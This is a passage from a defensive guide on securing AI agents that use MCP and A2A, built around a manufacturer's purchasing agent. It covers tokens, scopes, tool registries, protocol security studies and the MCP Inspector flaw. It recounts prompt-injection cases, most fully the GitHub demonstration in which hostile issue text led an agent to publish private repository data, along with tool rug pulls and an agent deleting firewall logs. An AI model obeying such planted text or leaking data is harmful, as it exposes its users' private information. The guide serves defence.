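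The clearest example of A2A in production is on phones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and agents inside apps. Celia can hand a long job to an app's agent, operate the app's screens through it, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect with assistants from Huawei and other phone makers, so people can send messages and start calls through an assistant. The foundation mentions "dual authorization" for these actions but doesn't explain who authorises what.

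These accounts come from the body that promotes the standard and include no usage volumes. They also describe an assistant and apps on one phone, where the phone's maker can decide which apps take part. Two companies that buy and sell through their agents have no third party with that control. The foundation also reports production use in supply chains and financial services, but describes none of those systems in detail.

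### Does a deployer need A2A as well as MCP?

Some developers doubt that A2A is needed. *A2A vs MCP Protocol Relationship*, an account of a community discussion, starts from an event where the presenters connected agents to each other with MCP alone. Lin reports a similar argument on the programmers' forum Hacker News about whether A2A solves a real operational problem or only adds another layer.

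The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* argues that tools and agents behave differently. A tool takes structured inputs and usually answers once, while an agent can ask questions, change its approach and continue a job over many exchanges. In the project's example, a mechanic's agent uses MCP to read a car's fault codes and raise the lift, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. The project concedes that a remote agent could offer some well-defined skills through MCP.

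The stock question is arguably one of those skills, since it has fixed inputs and a short answer. Since the project wrote its reply, MCP has also added an extension for long jobs and a way for a server to ask the user for more information before it finishes a call. A2A still adds a standard description of an outside agent, a common set of task states and a defined way to pause for authorisation. These would help a manufacturer whose agent negotiates with dozens of suppliers, but a manufacturer whose agent only looks up prices from three could manage with MCP. If Harlow offers both protocols, an MCP tool that accepts only a part number and a quantity also gives the purchasing agent less room to disclose anything else.

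### Other protocols, and three that share the name ACP

A vendor that advertises support for "ACP" could mean any of three protocols. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol is now part of A2A. The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors with coding agents. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, covers purchases through AI assistants.

| Protocol | Purpose | Who started or maintains it | Maturity | What a deployer should ask |
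|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Agents find and identify each other on an open network with no central authority | Open-source project led by Gaowei Chang | White paper and open-source code | Who checks that a verified identity belongs to a business we would deal with? |
| Agora | Agents agree on a message format for each kind of exchange and reuse it | University of Oxford researchers | Research design from 2024 | Who approves a new format before our agent uses it? |
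| Agent Client Protocol | Code editors work with coding agents | Open-source project that began with the editor Zed | In use in Zed, JetBrains editors, Claude Code and Codex | Which folders can the agent read and change? |
| AG-UI | Agents exchange updates and input with the app a person is using | The software company CopilotKit | Open source since 2025 | Does the screen show the exact action before it happens? |
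| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Authorises payments that agents make | Google with payment companies | Over 60 supporting organisations by April 2026 | What evidence of consent will we hold in a dispute? |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Shopping from product search to checkout | Google with retailers | Published in 2026, works with AP2 | Which steps can the agent complete alone? |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Checkout inside an AI assistant | OpenAI and Stripe | Published in 2025 | Who handles refunds and mistaken orders? |

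Despite its everyday use in editors, the Agent Client Protocol calls for caution. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, note that it lets an agent read and write files directly, doesn't limit which folders the agent can access, and makes permission for running tools optional. A deployer therefore has to confine the coding agent by other means, such as an isolated workspace.

The same paper expands ANP as "Agent Negotiation Protocol". The reference list in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the original white paper, by Chang and colleagues, has "Agent network protocol" in its title. "Negotiation" is misleading because it describes only one of ANP's three layers. Another handles identity and encrypted communication, and the third handles the discovery of agents and their abilities. Zheng and Zhang also discuss an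 Agent Communication Protocol that was still evolving in 2026, well after IBM's protocol of that name had merged into A2A, so their results for "ACP" need the same care.

### Two comparisons of the protocols' security

Anbiaee and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. They listed twelve weaknesses, such as poor identity checks, credentials that last too long and unsigned updates. For each protocol, they scored the likelihood and impact of each weakness from one to three, multiplied the two scores, and counted a result of six or nine as high risk. They rated MCP and Agora as high risk during operation and A2A as moderate, while ANP's ratings were mixed. ANP did best at the setup stage because it ties identities to cryptographic keys. No protocol was low-risk throughout, and updates posed a medium to high risk in all four.

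The scores are expert judgements about designs, not counts of incidents, and at least one is out of date. The study gives A2A a lower score because its cards lack signatures, but the protocol has supported signed cards since July 2025. The study's broader point about optional safeguards still holds, because A2A doesn't require cards to be signed.

Their one experiment tested MCP on the task of authorising a payment. The client could use two servers, one genuine and one hostile, that each offered a tool with the same name. When the client took the first match, all 100 requests went to the hostile server if it was listed first, and none did if it was listed second. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, 52 of 100 requests went to the hostile server. These results follow almost directly from the selection rules, so they don't predict how often a commercial agent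 would make this mistake. They do confirm that MCP itself won't prevent it, but the host can by tying each tool to a particular server that the deployer has approved.

Zheng and Zhang tested five protocols more formally. They turned the rules in each protocol's documents into a mathematical model and had a program check every situation the model could reach against 11 security principles. The program found 33 breaches. Some break a protocol's own rules, but in others the protocol only lacks a rule that the researchers think it should have. For example, A2A doesn't stop an agent from passing on more permissions than it received.

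The researchers also write that A2A does not address audit records. The version 1.0 specification does recommend audit trails for sensitive operations but doesn't require them, so a remote agent can still comply with A2A without keeping any.

### What goes wrong when protocols are joined

Zheng and Zhang then modelled five ways of joining protocols or chaining servers, and 20 of their 21 checks failed. Examining each protocol alone would not reveal any of these failures. The worst case was when one tool server passes calls on to another, which failed all five checks. Text from the second server can reach the client unfiltered, and credentials can be passed further than their owner intended. A deployer that approved the first server may not know that the second exists.

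These results are preliminary. The models contain only two or three agents, and the researchers are withholding the full details while they report the faults to software makers. A small model can still prove that the rules allow a harmful sequence of steps, but it can't show how often real systems would follow it. Anbiaee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the designs. Because the protocols establish identity and trust in different ways, joining them can cause one party to be mistaken for another, downgrade a connection to weaker rules, or let someone relay a message where it doesn't belong.

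Suppose the manufacturer's host asks a buyer to confirm every contract amendment that the purchasing agent makes through MCP. The purchasing agent can also reach the company's legal agent over A2A, and the legal agent can amend contracts without asking anyone. If the purchasing agent delegates an amendment to the legal agent, the buyer never sees it, even though both agents have followed their rules. The manufacturer can prevent this by having the contracts server require proof of approval for every amendment, whichever agent sends it.

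A bridge between protocols can also discard information. A gateway might check the signature on Harlow's card and then present Harlow's agent to the purchasing agent as an ordinary MCP tool. The host would see only a tool name, which another server could also use. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that a bridge preserve the other party's identity and abilities, along with the origin of what that party sends. According to Zheng and Zhang, none of the protocols sets security rules for the bridge, and its actions may not appear in either side's records. Whoever runs the gateway, in this case the manufacturer, has to set those rules and keep those records.

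## Deciding which tools, servers and outside agents to connect

Before the manufacturer writes rules for a gateway, it has to decide what its purchasing agent should be able to reach. The work has six steps:

1. Decide whether the task needs an agent.
2. Classify the data the agent would reach and the actions it could take.
3. Choose the connections.
4. Vet each server and outside agent.
5. Record the approved ones, with their versions, in a registry.
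6. Review them when something changes.

### Does the task need an agent?

McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* bases the choice of whether to use an agent on how much the work varies. Investor onboarding and regulatory disclosures follow tight rules and predictable logic. An agent can add more uncertainty than value to these tasks because a language model may treat the same input differently each time. Agents help more when cases differ. In McKinsey's example, a financial-services company used agents to extract complex financial information, and its staff had less to check by hand.

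The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks as well, including dropping low-value processes altogether.

In the manufacturer's case, a language model is well suited to handling a request that a foreman makes in his own words. An ordinary program is better for checking that an invoice matches an order, because it can compare the numbers and will give the same answer every time. If 120 of the 200 monthly orders repeat an earlier one, a reordering system could handle those and leave 80 for the agent. The reordering system also can't mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction.

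### Low-risk tasks only, and the firms that go further

The joint guidance from six agencies says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends starting with little access and autonomy, expanding both in stages, and evaluating agents continuously to decide when to extend or reduce them. It takes this position because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. Until they mature, it says, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise reversibility over efficiency.

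Many organisations have already gone further. The guidance notes at the outset that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency, one of the six agencies, mentions agents that query health records. In the practitioner survey that Stein cites, 44% of 69 respondents used agents for finance and banking and 17% for legal compliance. ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?* quotes industry figures who say that agents can already reconcile accounts, and that PayPal and Amazon let agents make purchases. Default settings are loosening too. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which its coding agent asks for permission less often, the default on several Claude Code plans.

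The case for using agents beyond low-risk tasks is that complicated work offers the largest gains and often involves sensitive data. Prices and contracts are confidential, so a strict reading of the advice would rule out most of purchasing. The agencies also set no threshold for "low-risk", and they recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for such actions. *7 MCP Risks CISOs Should Consider and How to Prepare* (Sojan, 2026), written for the security vendor Darktrace, is more permissive. It recommends classifying any agent that touches production systems or sensitive data as high-risk and adding controls to match.

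None of this shows that wider use is safe. Adoption figures count the firms that took the risk but don't show what happened to them, and much of the case for wider use comes from companies that sell agents, advice or security. The agencies' caution fits some actions better than others. A wrong price lookup wastes a few minutes of a buyer's time, while a buyer who pays a fraudster may never get the money back. A deployer can therefore apply the low-risk test to each action as well as to the agent as a whole.

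For the purchasing agent, the stages might look like this. The agencies give no numbers, so the manufacturer has to choose its own.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up prices and drafts orders | A buyer creates every order | 400 drafts without a serious error |
| 2 | Creates orders at contract prices, up to €2,000 | A buyer creates larger orders and checks a sample of the rest | 400 more orders without a serious error, and a tested way to cancel orders |
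| 3 | Prepares payments for invoices that match an order | Finance staff release every payment | A separate decision by the finance director |

At 200 orders a month, the agent handles 400 orders in two months. If it makes no serious error, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 in 400, or 0.75%. (With no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) That still allows for up to 1.5 serious errors a month, which may be tolerable for orders that a buyer can cancel but hardly for payments. The estimate also covers only ordinary mistakes, so the manufacturer learns little about how the agent will behave when someone tries to deceive it. The count has to start again with a new model or tool.

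### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, which would separate a tool for public weather data from one for health records. The joint guidance recommends rating actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Both methods are useful but can miss a dangerous combination of tools.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed checking whether a combination of tools gives one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. With all three, anyone who can put text in front of the model may be able to make it fetch private data and send it out. MCP makes this combination easy to create because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes a single server provides all three. GitHub's official server could read public comments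 that anyone can write, read private code and publish changes. Vendors have usually fixed such faults in their own products by blocking the route through which data could be sent out, but no vendor can do this for a company that assembles its own set of tools. Willison therefore advises against combining all three at all.

Here is the test applied to the purchasing agent's 18 tools and its A2A link:

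| Tools | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail: search messages, read a message, open an attachment | Yes | Yes, from anyone | Possibly, if a message loads images from the web |
| Mail: look up a contact | Yes | Little | No |
| Mail: send a message | No | No | Yes |
| Mail: delete a message | No | No | No |
| Contracts: the five reading tools | Yes | Some, where suppliers wrote the text | No |
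| Contracts: create an order, amend a contract, mark an order as approved | No | No | No |
| Payments: look up an invoice, check a payment | Yes | Some, in invoices | No |
| Payments: issue a payment | No | No | Yes, in the payment reference |
| Payments: change a supplier's bank details | No | No | No |
| A2A link to suppliers' agents | No | Yes, from suppliers | Yes |

The mail server has all three features by itself, so disconnecting contracts and payments would protect those records but leave the company's emails exposed. Removing only the tool for sending messages would not be enough either, because the agent could still send text to a supplier's agent or put it in a payment reference.

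The mail-reading connection is therefore the best one to split off. The manufacturer could give the four mail-reading tools to a separate agent with no other connections, and block it from loading web images. This agent would pass on only a supplier number, part number, quantity and invoice number, in fixed fields that ordinary software checks. Passing on a written summary would undo this protection because, as the NSA warns, one agent's output can carry hostile instructions into the next.

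Supplier text would still reach the purchasing agent through contracts, invoices and quotes, but the split means that only the manufacturer's own suppliers can get text to it, rather than anyone with an email address. The manufacturer can limit that text further by accepting only a price, a date and a quote number over A2A, and sending any other text to a buyer.

The test covers only data theft, so it misses some dangerous combinations. An agent that reads emails and changes bank details could lose a great deal of money without revealing any secrets. The manufacturer should also ask which tools an ordinary order requires. Four of the seven tools that change something are unnecessary, because staff can do their jobs instead: deleting messages, amending contracts, marking orders as approved and changing bank details. Without these four tools, the purchasing agent would have ten tools and the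 mail reader four. The servers would still offer the removed tools, so the agents' access tokens must not permit them.

### Narrow tools, and what the count of 177,436 tools measures

Deployers should choose a narrow tool if one will do the task, because some tools can do far more than the task requires. A payment tool has one clear purpose, but a browser tool can open the payment company's site or any other site. Stein points out that a browser tool can download either a necessary file or malware, so people have to review its individual uses, which becomes laborious.

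Developers, however, are moving toward general-purpose tools. In Stein's study, these tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can make changes.

The best-known result of Stein's study is that action-taking tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, misread this as a share of all tools.

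Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and a catalogue called Smithery, and kept 19,388 that were real and described their tools clearly. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of them, which offer 42,498 tools. The download figures come from two public software libraries, so they miss servers that run on the web and ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing the manufacturer's mail server only to search messages would count as four uses of reading tools and two of action-taking tools. The rise to 65% therefore shows that developers increasingly install servers that can act, not that 65% of agents' tool calls change something.

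The number of public servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew at a similar rate over the same period, about 36-fold.

### Vetting a server

Vetting a server starts with checking who wrote it and who maintains it now. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers, including some that handle files, browsers and office software, no longer have active maintainers. It recommends using supported projects where possible and applying the strictest code review available. Older servers also may not meet MCP's current authentication rules, which its maintainers have tightened four times (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

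An abandoned server can also leave behind a web address that someone else can buy. OX Security, a security company, studied 15,465 servers in three public registries, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. More than 100 of the 5,095 web hostnames it found no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the old server to any agent that still had the address. Nearly 16% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including in Russia and China. MCP has no concept of region, so a European manufacturer has to check where its own rules allow contract data to go, though a server outside the United States is not a problem in itself.

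A tool's or agent's name is poor evidence of who published it. The joint guidance warns of "squatting", in which attackers publish a tool or agent under a name identical or similar to a legitimate one. Some agent software automatically looks up tool names in public registries, and according to the NSA, attackers have used matching names to make it load their code. The manufacturer should copy the server's address from the service's own website and tie each tool to that server. It should also read the tools' descriptions, because models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The agencies recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language.

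For private data, the NSA prefers a server that the deployer runs locally. The manufacturer already does this for contracts. A local server would help less with mail, since the mail provider already holds the messages, but a third party's mail server would let another company read them. Local servers also need limits, such as an isolated environment without access to unrelated files.

Local hosting also lets an organisation pin a version, which means installing only that version until somebody approves another. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly. Keeping to approved versions takes some discipline, because installation commands often fetch the newest version, as in an example that Stein calls typical. Pinning is not really possible on a web server, because its operator can replace the code at any time while reporting the same version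 number.

### What to record in the registry

A registry is the deployer's maintained list of approved servers, tools and agents, with their versions. A listing in a public registry does not amount to approval, since OX Security found the dead addresses in public registries. The NSA recommends recording each component's version, patch history and known security concerns. The manufacturer's entry for the payments server might read:

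| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | The payment company, on its own web domain |
| Responsible person | Finance systems manager |
| Purpose and data | Paying suppliers, confidential financial data |
| Approved tools | Look up an invoice, check a payment, issue a payment |
| Versions | Server 4.2 (as reported by the server), MCP 2026-07-28 |
| Tool definitions | Copy saved on 3 November 2026 |
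| Known flaws | None open |
| Next review | After any change, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest |

An entry for Harlow's agent would hold the address of its Agent Card, the public key the two companies exchanged, and the requests the purchasing agent may send. The agencies recommend refusing any agent or key missing from the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running.

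### When a tool changes after approval

Tools are usually approved once, but they keep changing. According to the NSA, the operator of a trusted server can often change what the server does or what data it reaches without new approval, and users may never find out. Acharya and Gupta call a deliberate change of this kind a "rug pull". In one demonstration using WhatsApp messages, a server showed a harmless tool description at installation and a malicious one later.

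A standing permission makes this worse. OX Security tested Claude Code with an older model, Haiku 3.5, and a malicious server that first asked for a harmless file. The user chose "always allow", and the server then obtained a sensitive file without another permission prompt, as Muncaster reports. Anthropic replied that the setting works as documented. Staff who click "always allow" may think they are approving one file when they are also approving later requests they haven't seen.

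The manufacturer can save a copy of every approved tool's name, description and inputs, and have its gateway compare the server's current list with that copy. If a tool has changed, the gateway blocks it until someone reviews the change. Most changes will be harmless, such as a new option to send a message later. The comparison cannot detect new code behind an unchanged description, so the manufacturer also needs to monitor what the tool does. None of the three MCP security benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compared fully covers changes after approval, so test scores cannot rule out this risk.

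Events such as a new owner, a new model or an additional tool should also prompt a review. For example, if the manufacturer gave its mail reader a web search tool, the mail reader could send private data out in its search terms, and it would then have all three features in Willison's test.

### Unapproved servers and the MCP Inspector flaw

A registry covers only the connections that people have reported. Sojan expects more employees to set up agents without their company's approval. The NSA recommends regular network scans for MCP servers that lack a login, have known flaws, run without approval or have uncontrolled internet access. It also advises comparing each scan with the last, because servers can change the network ports they use.

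Scans will miss some servers. A local server that uses standard input and output doesn't listen on the network, so the manufacturer has to look for it in the lists of software installed on staff computers. An outside web server appears only in outgoing traffic. The manufacturer can detect it by sending that traffic through a filter that permits only approved addresses, which the NSA also recommends.

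These searches should include more than servers, as a flaw in MCP Inspector shows. Inspector is an official program that developers use to test MCP servers, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-49596 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The part of Inspector that starts servers on the developer's computer did not check who was sending it requests, so a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could run commands on the computer. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and lists every version before 0.14.1 as vulnerable.

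According to Lumelsky's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (2025), one researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025 and Oligo Security reported it on 18 April. The public record followed on 13 June, eleven weeks after the first report. Version 0.14.1 of MCP Inspector requires a secret token by default and checks where requests come from. CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-49596* describes automated attempts to exploit the flaw, in which attackers scanned the whole internet for vulnerable copies.

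A company that listed only its agents and servers would not have known that it had Inspector. Even one that knew could have missed some copies, because some projects install their own in addition to the developer's main copy. Lumelsky advises updating each of them. A project pinned to version 0.14.0 stays vulnerable until someone changes the pin. The manufacturer therefore needs a named person who follows vulnerability notices, checks them against the registry and can approve an urgent update.

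Some disputed weaknesses are never fixed centrally. In April 2026, OX Security reported what it called a systemic flaw in Anthropic's MCP development kits and claimed it could affect up to 200,000 installations. Muncaster reports that Anthropic called the behaviour expected, so each affected project had to make its own fix. For a weakness like this, the manufacturer has to ask each server's maintainer whether the server is affected and what they have done about it.

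## Giving an agent an identity and limited permissions

The manufacturer now relies on access tokens to limit its purchasing agent to ten tools and its mail reader to four. It has to decide whose identity each agent uses, how the agent gets a token and what the token allows.

### Whose name goes in the log

An agent can act as the user, under its own identity, or under its own identity on a named user's behalf. Suppose a buyer called Lindt asks the purchasing agent to order bearings:

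| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the contracts server's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| As the user | Anything Lindt can do, including work unrelated to orders | "Lindt created order 5120" |
| Under its own identity | Anything the agent may do, whoever asks | "Purchasing agent created order 5120" |
| Under its own identity, for Lindt | Only what both Lindt and the agent may do | "Purchasing agent created order 5120 for Lindt" |

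Having the agent act as the user is the easiest option to set up, because Lindt can give the agent an existing key. But if someone later disputes the order, no one can tell from the log whether Lindt or the agent placed it. The manufacturer also can't cancel the key without cutting off Lindt.

An agent with only its own identity is easy to tell apart from others and to switch off, but it gives every requester the same powers. In an example from the joint guidance, this let an employee outside the IT department get an agent to delete firewall logs. The arrangement suits jobs that no individual requests, such as a nightly search for overdue invoices.

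The third arrangement fits the purchasing agent best, but it takes more work because the contracts server has to check Lindt's permissions as well as the agent's, and log both names.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend making every agent a "distinct principal" with its own identity and cryptographic keys or certificates. If the mail reader and the purchasing agent shared a credential, the manufacturer could not cancel it without stopping both agents.

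Ordinary OAuth comes close to the third arrangement, because the authorization server can identify both the person who consented and the client that requested access. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, compares the agent to a fiduciary, someone who uses another person's authority for a limited purpose. But a client ID identifies software that may be running in many places. If the agent vendor used one client ID for all its customers, the payment company's log would identify the product but not the particular agent.

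### An MCP authorization from start to finish

MCP's login rules cover only servers on the web, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes them optional. The NSA reports that many implementations have no login.

The rules involve an authorization server, which logs people in, asks for their consent and issues tokens. The MCP server only checks the tokens. Here is what happens when the purchasing agent first connects to the payments server:

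1. The client sends a request without a token. The payments server refuses it with error 401 and points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The refusal may also name the scope that the client needs.
2. The client chooses an authorization server and fetches its description, which includes an identifier called the issuer. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client must discard the description if the issuer differs from the one it used to find the page. This stops an attacker's site from posing as an honest authorization server.
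3. The client identifies itself with a client ID. If the manufacturer and the payment company have already agreed on one, the client uses that.
4. The client opens a login page in Lindt's browser. Its request names the scope it wants and the server that will receive the token. Lindt logs in and approves the request.
5. The browser returns a one-time code to the client, often together with the issuer's identifier. The client compares this identifier with the one it recorded in step 2.
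6. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also sends a secret that matches a fingerprint it supplied in step 4, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it alone.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token attached, and attaches the token to every later request too. Each time, the payments server checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this server, and that it permits the operation.

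Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives an order of preference for step 3. The first choice is an agreed client ID. The second is a client metadata document, a page published by the client's maker, whose web address serves as the ID. This lets a client and a server with no earlier relationship work together. The third is dynamic registration, in which the client registers itself, and the last is asking the user to type in the details. The manufacturer already has a contract with the payment company, so an agreed ID suits it.

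MCP does not fix a format for the token's contents. In one common format they might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.payments.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "sub": "lindt",
  "client_id": "manufacturer-purchasing-agent",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:issue",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796116500
}
```

The last two numbers are the times of issue and expiry, 900 seconds apart. `sub` identifies the person who consented, and `aud`, short for audience, identifies the only server that should accept the token. The mail server would have to refuse this token.

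Clients must always ask for a token to be bound to one server, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the binding works only when the authorization server supports it. The manufacturer can check the binding in a test environment by presenting one server's token to another and confirming that the second refuses it.

Lindt's consent also differs from the manufacturer's permission, because a buyer might approve a scope that the manufacturer never meant an agent to have. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes Cross App Access, an addition that moves this decision from the individual to the organisation. A deployer without Cross App Access can ask its suppliers to limit which scopes each client ID may receive.

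### What a stolen token allows

If a thief copies a token at the moment it is issued, a 15-minute token is usable for at most 1/8,640 as long as a 90-day token. The shorter life gives the thief less time to find the token and work out how to use it.

It doesn't limit what the thief can do in those 15 minutes. At one call per second, there is time for 900 payments. Only a narrower scope, or limits that the payments server enforces, would prevent them:

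| Stolen token | Longest use | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, all four payment tools | 129,600 minutes | Read invoices, issue payments, change bank details |
| 15 minutes, all four payment tools | 15 minutes | The same |
| 15 minutes, reading tools only | 15 minutes | Read invoices and check payments |

An agent that works an eight-hour day needs 32 of these access tokens. To spare the user 32 logins, the authorization server can issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client exchanges for new access tokens. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that refresh tokens matter more for agents because an agent may keep working long after the user has left.

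Someone who steals the refresh token can get around the 15-minute limit. For clients that can't store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If the thief and the client both try to use the same token, the server can detect the reuse and cancel access. The manufacturer should still store refresh tokens at least as carefully as passwords.

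The rules for revoking tokens are less settled. The NSA wrote in May 2026 that MCP only recommends that tokens expire and sets no rules for refreshing, revoking or reusing them. The July version requires servers to reject expired tokens, but it still only recommends short lifetimes and doesn't specify how to revoke tokens.

How fast a revocation takes effect depends on how the server checks tokens. A server that checks each token with the authorization server can refuse a revoked one at once, but a server that only reads the token's contents and signature will accept it until it expires. A thief could then keep using a revoked 15-minute token for up to 15 minutes, or a 90-day token for months. The manufacturer can measure the delay by revoking a test token and timing how long the agent keeps working.

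### How scopes widen

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting an agent with low-risk reading tools and adding others when the agent needs them. Under MCP, if the purchasing agent has a token for reading invoices and tries to issue a payment, the payments server should reply with error 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then ask for a wider token, which Lindt may have to approve.

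If a server's first refusal names no scope, the client should request every scope the server advertises. When a server advertises everything it offers, clients will request everything, which can defeat the plan to limit the agent's permissions. The manufacturer should check the advertised scopes before connecting the agent and have the authorization server withhold any the agent doesn't need.

Permissions also tend to build up. When a client asks for an additional scope, MCP recommends that it request its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that reads invoices on Monday and issues one payment on Tuesday may therefore still hold both permissions on Wednesday. The joint guidance instead advises organisations to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and to revoke the extra rights as soon as the subtask ends. A deployer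 can do this by keeping payments out of the agent's everyday token and issuing a separate token for each batch of payments.

The server has to check more than whether the token has the correct scope. `payments:issue` permits payments in general, so the payments server still has to decide whether this invoice, supplier and amount are acceptable. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

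### Five versions of the login rules

When MCP launched in November 2024, its specification set no login rules and left clients and servers to agree on their own. The March 2025 changelog records the first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required clients to name the server that each token was for. According to its changelog, this was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The new version also classed MCP servers as services that check tokens, with a separate authorization server to issue them.

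The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol recommended client metadata documents and let servers request further scopes as needed, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The proposal for these documents also made dynamic registration merely optional.

Dynamic registration is now deprecated, according to the July 2026 changelog from Model Context Protocol, although the May announcement of the release candidate did not list it among the deprecated features. It still works with authorization servers that don't accept metadata documents. One drawback, Dissanayaka explains, is that the authorization server has to store a record for every short-lived client that registers.

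The other change in July concerns step 5 of the walkthrough. One client may deal with many authorization servers, and a dishonest one could trick it into handing over a code that an honest one issued. Checking the issuer prevents this, but the rule has two parts:

| Response from the authorization server | What the client must do |
|---|---|
| Includes an issuer | Compare it with the recorded issuer, and reject a mismatch |
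| Has no issuer, though the server advertises that it sends one | Reject the response |
| Has no issuer, and the server doesn't advertise one | Go ahead |

Dissanayaka calls issuer validation a firm requirement for clients, but it applies only when the response includes an issuer. Authorization servers "should" send one but don't have to, so a client that follows every rule can still accept a response without it. The maintainers expect to require an issuer in a later version, and the release candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol says clients will eventually have to reject responses without one. Until then, the manufacturer should ask whether its suppliers' authorization servers send the issuer.

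### The GitHub server and the procurement agent

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) shows what can happen when an agent has all of a user's access. Researchers at the security company connected Claude's desktop program to a GitHub account that had a public repository (a store of code and its history) and several private ones. They posted an issue with hostile text in the public repository, as any outsider could. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's plans to move to South America and a salary.

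The server worked on the user's account, so it could reach everything the user could, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. The NSA similarly objects that users gave the tools blanket access instead of permission for particular repositories. It attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", but Invariant Labs, which ran the demonstration, says that the tools were trustworthy and the server's code had no flaw. A deployer therefore could not have prevented the leak by vetting the server.

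A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. The agent might still have followed the hostile text, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private files. Such a token doesn't work for a task that needs both repositories. For that case, Invariant Labs suggests a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session, though it also sells the software that enforces the rule.

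In January 2026, GitHub improved how its server handles permissions, which now depends on the type of token (GitHub, 2026). With an older "classic" token, the server hides tools that the token doesn't permit. With a newer "fine-grained" token, it shows every tool, and GitHub refuses calls that the token doesn't cover. The fine-grained token can still be stricter, because its owner can limit it to chosen repositories, which the demonstration showed was needed. A classic token that permits access to private code covers every repository the user can reach.

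In the joint guidance's hypothetical procurement case, a company gave its procurement agent broad access to contracts and payments to reduce friction, and other agents came to trust whatever it produced. An attacker then used a minor tool to exploit that access.

If each token had worked at only one server, the minor tool would have received no credential for contracts or payments. The attacker could still have used the tool's output to mislead the model into calling those servers, so the agent's own permissions matter as well. If its token for the contracts server hadn't allowed amendments, the server would have refused any the model requested.

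Giving the agent a separate identity would have helped less, because the log already showed the right agent. Also recording the person behind each request might have helped, since an approved payment with no buyer's name would stand out.

### Why a server must not pass a token on

If the contracts server has to look up a supplier's credit limit in the manufacturer's accounting service, it must get a separate token for that service. MCP forbids it from forwarding the token that the purchasing agent sent, even though that would be the simplest method.

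Forwarding a token works only if the accounting service accepts tokens meant for another server. If it does, anyone who steals a token from the contracts server can use it in accounting too. If several services accept each other's tokens, one compromised service gives an attacker access to the rest.

Forwarding the token can also make the records misleading, because the accounting service may log the request as coming from the purchasing agent when the contracts server sent it. If clients can use the same tokens to call the accounting service directly, they can also bypass the contracts server's limits, such as a cap on the number of requests.

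It isn't always clear whether a product follows MCP's rules on tokens. GitHub's January update lets companies run a shared MCP server with what GitHub calls "OAuth token forwarding", so users no longer have to manage personal tokens. That sounds like token passthrough, which MCP prohibits. Companies using this mode should ask GitHub which service the tokens are for and whether the shared server checks this.

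### When one agent asks another

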